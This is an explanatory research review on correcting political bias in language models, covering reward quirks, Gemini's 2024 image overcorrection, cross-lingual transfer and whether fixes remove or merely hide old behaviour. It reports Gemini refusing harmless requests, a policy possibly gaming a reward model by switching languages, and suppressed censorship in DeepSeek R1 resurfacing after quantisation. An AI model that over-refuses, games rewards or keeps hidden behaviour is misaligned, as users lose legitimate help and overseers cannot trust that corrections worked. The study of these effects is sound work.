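OpenAI's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces part of the habit to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop during training spread the habit to other modes. If a reward slightly favoured one political side's vocabulary, that vocabulary could spread in the same way and would be harder to spot.

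### Gemini's images in 2024

In the best-known overcorrection on a politically sensitive subject, Google's Gemini chatbot produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings in February 2024, and apparently refused to generate images of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped it from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) describes complaints from critics, including Elon Musk, who called the company "woke".

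Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

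Raghavan's post doesn't say what the tuning consisted of or give any information about the data. The tuning could have been training on human labels, instructions added to users' prompts, or both. The case therefore can't establish that RLHF causes overcorrection, but it shows how a sensible rule for one kind of request can go wrong when a system applies it to another. Tests that included historical scenes and required the people in them to fit the period would probably have exposed the problem before launch.

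### Previewing spillover with a prompt

Before training, a developer can put a few of the planned examples in the original model's prompt and ask about other topics, which takes almost no effort. Independent evidence suggests that text in a prompt can shift a model's politics on subjects the text doesn't cover. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that, without any training, models' stated beliefs shifted towards the political side of material they had read in depth. The shifts did not seem to depend mainly on information about the tested topics.

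Graham and colleagues recommend the preview as a guide to the direction of spillover. Their results for the left-leaning economics data support this. Five examples in the prompt moved the model left by an average of 0.15 across the ten political categories, and training moved it left by 0.20, only about 0.05 more.

For the right-leaning data, the preview failed to predict how training would affect other topics. Prompting moved the model by only 0.01 on average, while training moved it right by 0.20. On criminal justice, prompting moved it left by 0.11, while training moved it right by 0.31. But on economics itself, the same prompts produced most of the shift that training did. A developer who saw the expected change on economics and almost nothing elsewhere would have wrongly concluded that the data was safe. A shift in the preview is a useful warning, but the lack of one is only weak evidence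 that training will leave other topics unchanged.

### Changing the training data

Mixing ordinary examples into the training data partly reduces these shifts. Graham and colleagues combined each economics dataset with 200 everyday and coding questions, answered by the original GPT-4.1. The average rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02, though two of the ten categories still moved significantly. The leftward shift only halved, to 0.10, and remained significant in all ten categories. Graham and colleagues suggest that dilution works better against a slant that opposes the model's existing lean. This may not hold generally, since a right-leaning slant persisted despite much heavier dilution in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

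A developer can also include opposed pairs, which are examples that correct bias in both political directions. If a model leans left on most topics and the developer labels only its failures, nearly every correction will move an answer to the right, and the model could learn "be more conservative" as easily as "be fair". To separate the two lessons, the developer also needs examples that rate a right-leaning answer low and a fair one high, ideally on the same topics and in equal numbers, and can write them if the model doesn't produce them. None of these studies tested opposed pairs as a remedy for spillover, but the idea follows from both explanations, because balanced corrections wouldn't favor a partisan persona or consistently shift shared neurons in one direction.

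Opposed pairs don't prevent false balance, because every good answer in them may present two sides. The data also needs questions with settled answers.

### Testing unrelated topics

After training, the developer should test the model on subjects unrelated to the fix. General benchmarks are a poor substitute. All of Graham and colleagues' political models, including the ones that gave extreme answers, scored within one percentage point of the original model on a standard test of school mathematics.

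Training also did some damage outside politics. The researchers wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74. The model trained on right-leaning finance answers scored 0.51, while the one trained on right-leaning academic economics scored 0.82. The political content of the two datasets would not have predicted this difference.

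A reasonable test set for a fix to answers about American economic policy would include other political disputes, settled scientific and historical questions, prompts from users with dangerous beliefs, and everyday requests. It should also include neutral controls like the jigsaw question, because a large change there would suggest that training had disturbed the model generally.

Even a wide test set covers only the problems someone thought of, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own categories. To find some of the others, a developer can run the original and trained models on a random sample of real requests and ask reviewers to describe any differences, without telling them what the fix was for.

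## Whether a fix carries over to other languages

The PaLM 2 fix used English answers and English test questions, but people use chatbots in dozens of languages. Writing and rating 300 answers in each would take a lot of work, so developers will hope the English correction carries over. It probably does, mostly, between widely used languages. But the model can still be slanted in any language where its answers were originally off by a different amount than in English.

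### English training moved five languages together

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, to find out whether a multilingual model has one set of political opinions or a separate set for each language. They changed the model's opinions using only English data, then checked whether its opinions in other languages changed too. Simply comparing its answers across languages can't settle the question, because separate sets of opinions might happen to agree.

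The researchers started with 15 models and the 239 voting-guide statements that Ceron and colleagues had used to study rewording. Each model had to agree or disagree with every statement in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. With six versions of each statement, 12 prompt templates and 30 answers per prompt, each model gave 516,240 answers per language. Only six models passed at least half of the stability checks on average, and they dropped the rest.

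Before any training, the overall left-right stance across the six models did not differ significantly between English and any other language, although surveys show that public opinion differs between European countries. There were a few gaps on single issues. Most clearly, the models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

The researchers then trained two of the six models, Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, using DPO with LoRA. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing sentences from English-language party manifestos in seven countries and presented each with the answer options in both orders, which gave 20,000 examples. To push a model left, they marked agreement as the preferred answer for left-wing sentences and disagreement for right-wing ones. To push it right, they reversed the preferences. Half the preferred answers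 were agreement and half disagreement, so the model couldn't succeed by learning to agree with everything.

The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages. After training, Phi-3.5 showed no significant differences between languages. Llama 3.1 showed only one, on expanding the welfare state, after training toward right-leaning views. Training toward the right had a larger effect than training toward the left because both models started out left-leaning.

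This is good evidence that these models don't have five separate sets of opinions, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none. The test compares languages on one policy issue at a time, using between 16 statements (migration) and 55 (economic policy), so it could easily miss a moderate gap on migration.

Training also made the models worse at answering outside English. The share of answers that clearly agreed or disagreed fell from 99.4% to 96.3% in English, but from 98.1% to 86.5% in French and from 97.8% to 87.0% in Spanish. The comparison is rough because the figures before training average six models, while those after training average four trained versions of two models. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models may have refused more often or replied in English.

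For a developer with a neutrality fix, the bigger limits come from the study's design. All five languages are Western and have plenty of training text, and the study used 20,000 examples, far more than 300. The training also pushed opinions towards one side instead of making them neutral.

### Sixteen languages that start in different places

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured where 11 models from nine developers stand on 14 topics in 16 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Japanese and Swahili. The study did not train any models, so its results show where they stand before anyone corrects them.

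For every combination of model, language and topic, they had the model write ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten under a neutral request. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple classifier learned to separate that combination's "for" passages from its "against" passages, and the researchers then applied it to the neutral ones. If the classifier gives a neutral passage a 70% chance of belonging with the "for" side, the passage scores

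$$2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$$

on a scale from −1 to +1. The average over the neutral passages is the model's neutral point. Because the model writes both extremes itself, in the same language, the method doesn't need a definition of the political centre that works in both Cairo and Tokyo.

The neutral point depended much more on the language than on the model. Language, alone or combined with topic, explained 62% of the systematic variation, while all effects involving the model explained 12%. On all 14 topics, the neutral point also had a wider spread across languages than across models, typically 3.4 times as wide.

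Most of this variation came from particular combinations of language and topic, and hardly any came from a language leaning the same way on every topic, as these averages over the 11 models show. Positive numbers are closer to the "for" side, zero is the average of the 16 languages on that topic, and one unit is roughly the standard deviation of individual passages' scores.

| Topic | English | French | Arabic | Japanese |
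|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | −0.25 | +0.71 | −0.96 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.47 | +0.43 | −0.18 |
| Healthcare | −0.70 | +0.02 | −0.13 | +0.22 |

Japanese is 1.48 below English on democracy and 0.92 above it on healthcare, so no single correction for Japanese would work on both.

English and French are also 0.92 apart on immigration, which is surprising because Weeber and colleagues found the Western languages similar. The results may differ because the two studies used different models, and because writing a whole news article leaves much more room for emphasis than agreeing or disagreeing with a sentence. Some of the gap may also come from translation, since Amayuelas and colleagues gave every model the same single translation of each prompt phrase. Swapping near-synonyms within a language moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and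 0.09 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain part of the language effect, but it would have to matter considerably more than synonym swaps to explain all of it.

Those systematic differences are much smaller than the effect of wording. About 88% of the total variation was between prompts on the same topic in the same language. Human readers also agreed only moderately with the classifier on single passages, though they agreed more on topic averages, so the table's overall pattern is more reliable than its 12 individual measurements.

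A more conventional test supports the same conclusion. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on the Political Compass questionnaire in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction. Every model's position differed significantly between languages on both the economic and the social scale. On the social scale, the number of language pairs that differed significantly, out of 91, ranged from 16 for Qwen3-8B to 53 for Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use. The models often departed from the usual left-libertarian position in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian, none of which was among Weeber's five languages.

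### Why an equal shift leaves unequal errors

The two main findings are compatible because Weeber and colleagues measured how far answers move, while Amayuelas and colleagues measured where they start. For example, suppose a model's answers on immigration lean left by 0.20 in English and 0.35 in Arabic, but right by 0.05 in Turkish. Suppose also that training in English moves the answers in all three languages to the right by 0.20.

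| Language (invented figures) | Lean before | Shift | Lean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.20 left | 0.20 right | 0 |
| Arabic | 0.35 left | 0.20 right | 0.15 left |
| Turkish | 0.05 right | 0.20 right | 0.25 right |

The fix would look completely successful in an English test. But Arabic answers are still slanted, though less than before, and Turkish answers are five times as slanted as they were originally.

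If $e_L$ is the lean in language $L$ and $s$ is the shift, the lean after training is $e_L - s$. The gap between two languages is then

$$(e_A - s) - (e_B - s) = e_A - e_B$$

so it stays the same whatever the shift. Choosing a better $s$ only spreads the error around. A shift of 0.275 would leave English 0.075 too far right and Arabic 0.075 too far left, and Turkish would be worse off still. Weaker transfer changes the picture again. If Arabic received only 60% of the 0.20 shift, its remaining lean would be 0.23.

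Real models may well have this problem. In Aya Expanse 32B and Qwen3-32B, English was among the most left-libertarian of the 14 languages Gurgurov tested. A correction just large enough to bring English to the centre could therefore push some other languages past it. A model that repeated a government's line in Chinese but not in English would be an extreme case, because tests in English would show nothing to correct.

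However, a neutrality fix might not act as a shift. DPO on partisan manifestos rewards movement in one direction, whereas a reward for balanced answers sets a target. A model that has learned to present both sides fairly could do the same in Arabic and end up near zero wherever it started. The Weeber experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because its five languages started in nearly the same place. A simple test would settle the question, but none of these studies ran it. It would involve training a model towards neutrality in English and checking whether the gaps between its languages shrink on topics where they started far apart.

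It's also unclear whether a model should answer the same way in every language. A fair account of healthcare might stress different arguments in Japan and the United States. But Amayuelas and colleagues compared their results with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and found no significant match on any of the 11 topics they could check. This is weak evidence, because a test with only 16 languages could miss a real link, but it gives developers no reason to assume that the differences between languages reflect what local people think. Language is also a poor guide to which country's debate is relevant, since someone writing in Spanish may live in Madrid or Bogotá.

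### What happened with toxicity and stereotypes

Researchers have tested English-only training more thoroughly on toxic language (insults, threats and slurs). In the most encouraging experiment, *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. It then gave the models prompts in 17 languages designed to draw out toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt.

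Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts, and afterwards for 3.9%. The larger models improved less. Llama 3 8B fell from 64.2% to 20.1% and Aya 23 8B from 56.8% to 23.2%. The researchers think this is because they trained the larger models with a form of LoRA, which adjusts far fewer weights. LoRA may help keep a model from overfitting to a small political dataset, but if the researchers are right, it could also weaken the fix, and a developer should check for that.

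The transfer seems to happen because languages share parts of the model. In mGPT, Li, Yong and Bach found 36 neurons that promoted toxic words in several languages. DPO reduced the activity of these neurons, and reducing it by hand also lowered toxicity in all 17 languages. Political opinions could transfer between languages in the same way, though nobody has shown that they do.

A shared route works only if the model represents the other language much as it represents English. The researchers tested this by checking how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using the model's internal representations. The more often this worked for a language, the more toxicity fell in it (a correlation of 0.73). Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a related problem with refusals of harmful requests.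 Prompts in languages with little training text connected only weakly to the internal patterns behind safe behaviour in English, although this evidence is correlational.

The training made the models' text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a second model predicts the text, rose from 18.7 to 23.7 for mGPT, averaged over the languages, and also rose for the other models. The larger models also became more repetitive.

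Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, examined these side effects more closely, across 20 languages. They trained several models in English, using SFT or DPO, to reduce either toxicity or social stereotypes. The benefits often carried over, but whenever they did, the models got worse at some aspect of writing in other languages. In one example, a model produced a toxic continuation in German before the training and a harmless one afterwards, but the harmless one was not in German.

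The results also depended on the training method. DPO reduced toxicity in every model, while SFT on non-toxic comments increased it. For stereotypes, SFT on 95,000 sentences worked best, but it made the models much worse at answering questions and staying in the right language. DPO on only 1,100 pairs, the dataset closest in size to one for a political fix, reliably reduced stereotypes in the two Aya models, with some loss of fluency.

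Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to predict which languages would benefit. The sentence-matching measure worked for some models but not others. The amount of public web text in a language predicted toxicity reduction better, except for the Aya models. They recommend training in the language people will use with the model, especially if that language has little data.

For politics, Weeber and colleagues instead think a model is unlikely to behave differently in a language it has seen little of than it does in English, presumably because it has little besides English to draw on. The toxicity results make that hard to rely on. Developers should also check which language the model answers in, since a balanced English answer to a question in Italian could pass a neutrality test and still be useless to the person who asked.

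### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Those experiments used SFT or DPO. For reinforcement learning, the largest study uses logic and mathematics puzzles. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models in 11 languages, one language at a time, and tested each version in all 11. A program checked the answers, so the reward was equally accurate in every language. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on the kinds of puzzle the models were trained on.

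| Test language | English training | Training in the test language | Training on a mix of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 23.9 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 |

Training in English gave 87% of the available gain in German but only 54% in Swahili. Mixing the languages helped Swahili a little and lowered the gain on English puzzles from 25.9 to 23.8 points, which seems a modest loss. Every run had the same number of steps, so the mixed run had only about an eleventh of its training in each language.

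For some models, training in one language caused severe losses in another language on tasks outside the training set. The averages hide these losses, so Dobler and colleagues recommend testing broadly, even when most scores improve.

Logic puzzles have the same right answer in every language, which makes them an easier case than politics. Results on safety look less even. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data and by 20% in languages with little. In a test of Qwen3-8B, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that DPO cut the success rate of harmful requests from 14% to 9% in Italian and from 22% to 16% in Bengali, but left it at 95% in Swahili. Javanese also has little data, yet its rate was only 20% before DPO, so a lack of data can't fully explain the differences, and a developer can't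 safely infer the result in one such language from another.

Safety training can also reduce a model's usefulness more in other languages than in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Most of the non-English results showed a larger loss of usefulness than English did, and many of those also showed a smaller gain in safety. A fix for political topics that makes English answers slightly more cautious could make Thai answers evasive.

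### Reward models outside English

In RLHF, the learned reward can itself change with the language, a problem the puzzle experiment avoided. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four reward models and four model judges score the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Scores were higher in languages with less data. They were especially high in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and low in English, French and Italian. For the judges, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

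One test question was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both English and Ukrainian, a reward model ranked a good answer, which challenged the premise, above a bad one that accepted it. But it scored the bad answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the Ukrainian version passed a cut-off that rejected the English one.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. If the reward model adds the same bonus to every Ukrainian answer, the better of two Ukrainian answers still scores higher, and reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same question will favour it. The bonus does harm when training uses a fixed threshold, such as the minimum human rating that Hoffmann and colleagues set for their SFT answers. A developer who replaced those ratings with scores from a model that overrates Ukrainian answers would let slanted ones into the training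 set. In reinforcement learning, the policy could also get the bonus by switching languages, as Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn.

A judge that scores too generously may also give a mildly slanted Hindi answer the top mark. A balanced answer then can't score any higher, so the reward gives the policy no incentive to improve. This is a particular risk when rewards have only a few grades, as in Political Consistency Training.

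The standard check on reward models tests only whether the better answer in each pair scores higher, so it misses differences between languages in the share of answers a model accepts. The older reward models in the Zhou study ranked most pairs correctly, often more than 90% of them, but the share of answers they accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. *CroCo* (2026) finds that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and a recent Qwen judge rank answers well across 23 non-English languages. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they accept similar shares of answers in each language.

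*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models as judges in seven languages. The small model Phi-4-mini returned a usable verdict only 1.9% of the time in Yoruba and 45.9% of the time in Norwegian. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge in every language except Urdu, where it was a close second. On the comparisons that the non-English languages shared, judges did better in Hindi and Urdu than in Norwegian, so a country's wealth and the size of its web presence don't reliably predict how well judges do in its language either.

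Before training, a developer can translate a few balanced and slanted answers to the same question and check that the judge gives each answer about the same score in every language. A handful of translated answers per topic would be enough to expose a gap as large as the Ukrainian one.

### Translating labels, collecting new ones or testing first

Translating the labelled answers and keeping their ratings takes the least effort. If the ratings stay valid, 300 English answers become 4,500 labelled answers in 15 more languages with no new ratings. Translation also applies the same standard to every language, so differences between languages can't come from different raters.

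Slant often comes from the words that translate badly. Amayuelas and colleagues used software to check the 1,770 short phrases in their translated prompts. Two kinds of check both flagged 94 of the 225 words that express a stance, such as "supporting" or "critical of", and none of the 210 topic names. Some of those flags are probably false alarms caused by synonyms. But translating an answer, like paraphrasing it, can add a slant without lowering its high rating. A fluent speaker should reread at least the answers whose rating depends on a single phrase.

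Translated labels also keep the topics of the original dataset. The PaLM 2 dataset covers the Electoral College, which is not a dispute that divides people in Indonesia. Labels collected in the target language can cover local disputes, and the raters will recognise a local slur or party slogan. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a safety model trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages. The model beat models trained on translated English data on non-English tests, and it also improved in languages outside its training set.

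Native labels take far more work, however. Writing 172 neutral answers in each of 15 languages would take 860 to 1,725 hours at the drafting speed that Hoffmann and colleagues report, and the answers would still need rating. The developer would also need raters from several political sides in every language, or the fix would reflect the political lean of whichever raters were easiest to hire.

*Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) tests a method that ties preference training in another language to preferences the model has already learned in English. In Indonesian, it raised the average reward score of Mistral-7B's answers to 0.81, compared with −0.04 for ordinary SFT and DPO. That is a gain in general quality. Tying Indonesian to English is less attractive when the English preferences are in dispute.

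In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's internal activity as it writes instead of training it. Separate adjustments for each language reduced political lean unevenly, particularly in Asian languages with little data. The reductions were more consistent when the researchers first matched the other languages' internal representations to those of English. They acknowledge that using English as the reference may carry an English-centred bias into the other languages.

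The case for translation is stronger for grading answers than for training. According to the same review, translating text into English before classifying it works better than using a multilingual classifier for most languages with little data. But that result is for harmful content, which usually survives translation. A judge of political slant would miss any slant lost in translation.

Testing each language and topic should probably come before any fix, because it shows where fixes are needed. Weeber's results suggest that English labels may already fix much of the problem in French or German, so buying 300 more labels there could be a waste. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, point out that there is little evidence on how political bias varies across languages, so a developer can't look up which languages need fixing. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments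 of February 2026 also recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

The test has to be fairly large. Amayuelas and colleagues used ten neutral prompts per combination, which was enough for averages over 11 models but not for one model on one topic in one language. About 12% of the variation in their scores was systematic and 88% came from the prompts. With $n$ prompts per combination, the correlation to expect between two repeats of the test is therefore roughly

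$$\frac{12}{12 + 88/n}$$

Ten prompts give 0.58, and reaching 0.9 takes about 66. At 66 prompts per topic in each language, covering 14 topics in 16 languages takes nearly 15,000 prompts. A model judge can grade that many if the developer has checked the judge in each language, and people need to read only a sample.

The developer can then train on the English labels, run the test again, and spend the budget for native labels on the combinations of topic and language that are still furthest from the centre, perhaps immigration in Arabic and democracy in Japanese. Those new labels will probably affect other languages. Weeber and colleagues warn against treating each language's training data in isolation, because languages interact inside the model. A correction for Arabic could move English away from the centre again, so the developer needs to retest every language after each round of training,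 including the ones that had already passed.

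## Whether the old behaviour is removed or hidden

A corrected model can pass its tests in every language and still contain whatever produced its old answers. RLHF usually keeps a model close to the original, so training may suppress the old behaviour without removing it. Users can't tell which has happened from the model's current answers. The difference matters once someone compresses the model or trains it further, because behaviour that is still in the weights may come back.

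Researchers can look inside a model for traces of the old behaviour, or they can change the model and ask the old questions again.

### Partisan features in Llama 3.1

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the internals of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base version was only pretrained. Meta made the Instruct version from it with several rounds of SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, so the comparison is about preference training more broadly, not RLHF specifically.

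Tam used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. It had learned to tell Republicans from Democrats using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and the Instruct model's activity at layer 18 of 32. Given one tweet from each party, it had a 93.5% chance of scoring the Republican one higher. The probe amounts to a direction $\hat{\omega}$ in the model's internal space. A text that puts the model in state $h$ gets the score

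$$s = h \cdot \hat{\omega}$$

and positive scores are on the Republican side.

Both versions then completed 84 prompts, most on political, historical or scientific subjects. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The Instruct model called abortion access a complex topic and set out the arguments, and it described Medicare for All neutrally.

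| Measured on the 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into 32,768 components, only 64 of which are active at a time. Tam read the tweets that activated the most informative features and found that five of these features had recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy.

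The Instruct model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. About two thirds of that score was a constant that the autoencoder picked up from the congressional tweets. The feature that contributed most responds to formal writing with numbered points, which Republicans used more in those tweets. A developer who relied on the score would have tried to correct a right-wing lean that didn't exist.

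Tam also strengthened single features while the models wrote. When the anti-Biden feature was strengthened, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", and when the progressive one was, it called them a moral imperative. The Instruct model described the programmes neutrally both times. But in Tam's earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction did change its answers, sometimes towards the opposite side from the one intended. Tam therefore calls its neutrality functional rather than structural, meaning that its answers are normally neutral but it still distinguishes between the parties internally, which can affect what it writes.

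### What a readable feature proves

The probe measures whether the model recognises a politician's party, not whether it prefers one. Removing that knowledge could easily make the model less neutral, because a model that couldn't tell Republican from Democratic language would struggle to summarise both positions or notice a loaded word in its own draft.

The comparison also can't show how much of the partisan structure survived alignment, because Tam fitted the probe only to the Instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores have no clear partisan meaning without a probe of its own. Tam further argues that strengthening a feature shifted the internal scores of both models equally, while only the base model's text changed. The equal shift is simple arithmetic, though. Adding an amount $\alpha$ of a feature with direction $d$ gives

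$$(h + \alpha d) \cdot \hat{\omega} - h \cdot \hat{\omega} = \alpha\,(d \cdot \hat{\omega})$$

which doesn't depend on $h$, and so would be the same in any model. The informative result is the difference in the text.

Information that a probe can detect may also have little influence on a model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. The task isn't political, but the result shows that a small dataset can change how a model uses information it already represents,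 and that the change can make its answers worse on another kind of text.

Finally, Tam studied one fairly small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues provide some support, since they could shift four models' political answers by altering neurons that several topics shared. A system prompt doesn't remove the old behaviour from the model, because it doesn't change the weights. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that concepts a model had been told not to mention could still be detected inside it and still influenced its text.

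### Censorship in DeepSeek R1

Chinese models offer a more practical test, because outside developers have tried to train the Chinese government's line out of them and others have checked the results. The most studied is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after filtering out any that three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. In the other cases it gave a stock pro-government answer, such as that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China.

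R1 often has the information it leaves out of its final answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared its written reasoning with those answers on 99 heavily censored topics, such as the Hong Kong protests. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. In the cases Naseh and colleagues collected, however, R1 skipped the reasoning.

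Evidence also suggests that this kind of censorship enters after pretraining. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained a base version of Alibaba's Qwen to reproduce the internal activity of the instruction-trained version on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but not to China-sensitive prompts. The same procedure on a pair of Llama 2 models produced no such gap. This gives some hope that more training could undo the behaviour, though it can't establish that anyone installed it on purpose.

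### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 and released the result as R1 1776. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. The company built a multilingual classifier to recognise these topics, used it to select 40,000 prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on curated questions and answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* gives the same counts and adds that the prompts came from users.

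This looks like SFT rather than RLHF, and on a much larger scale than the fixes in the previous sections. It averages about 133 prompts per topic, compared with three or four answers per topic in the PaLM 2 experiment.

eWeek describes one change. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

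Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 describes a multilingual test of more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and model judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. It also reports that the model matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning. Naseh and colleagues later sent all 10,030 of their prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers.

R1 1776 did less well in a smaller test. TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reported in March 2025 that the model had refused many of 50 requests critical of the Chinese government when a developer put them in Chinese. The developer suspected that the fix had generalised poorly because much of the Chinese text that models learn from has been censored. The evidence was weak, since a model had translated the requests and the developer couldn't check the translations.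 An audit soon suggested another possible explanation.

### Refusals in the compressed version

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, audited a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, smaller than the 671-billion-parameter version described on Perplexity's model card. Their program has the model name sensitive topics, tests each with ordinary requests, and uses the refused topics to find more, rather than working from a fixed list of questions. They first tried it on Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, and it found over 80% of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse.

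The audit compared R1 1776 at full precision with a version quantised from 16 bits per weight to 8, which halves the memory the weights need. The 8-bit version refused questions on ten clusters of topics that the full-precision version answered. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision version described the protests, while the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and said it couldn't answer. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

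An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that its service had been running a quantised (compressed) version of the model, although the company had evaluated the unquantised version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. If the developer in TechCrunch's report used that service, compression could explain some of the Chinese refusals. The clean result on 10,030 prompts may come from a test run after the fix, or from the larger model.

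Nobody has established why compression had this effect, but rounding is a plausible explanation. Suppose the compressed format stores weights in steps of 0.01 and the fix raised each weight by 0.002. Rounding would then leave about four in five weights at the value they would have had without the fix, and raise the rest by 0.01, five times the intended change. The average change would still be 0.002, but it would vary much more from weight to weight. This could weaken a fix made of many small changes more than an older behaviour that rests on larger ones.

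The evidence on where the refusals came from also conflicts. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter R1, a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, refused a wide range of China-sensitive topics. Naseh and colleagues tested a model matching that description on their 10,030 prompts and found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers. The two studies used different prompts and definitions of censorship, and may have run the model at different numerical precision. The compressed R1 1776 still behaved differently from the full one, but it's hard to say how much of the old behaviour came back without knowing how strongly its parent model refused.

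*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as changeable, but not as a separate layer that can be removed to reveal a neutral model. R1 1776 fits that description quite well, since training changed its behaviour a great deal, but the change was fragile in at least one version. The paper also points out that DeepSeek's official app adds filters on the server, which can interrupt or overwrite an answer. Retraining the weights does not affect these filters.

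In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) controlled political refusals in Qwen models by adjusting internal activity while the models ran, instead of retraining them.

### Open and covert bias after preference training

A behaviour can also remain in answers that the usual test doesn't cover. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied this with racial bias. They trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods, including DPO and RLOO (a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model). Then they measured open bias with prompts that named a racial group, and covert bias with prompts that only quoted someone's dialect.

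The covert test used tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. The model read each one and gave a probability that the speaker had some trait, such as being brilliant. For trait $t$, the score over $n$ pairs is

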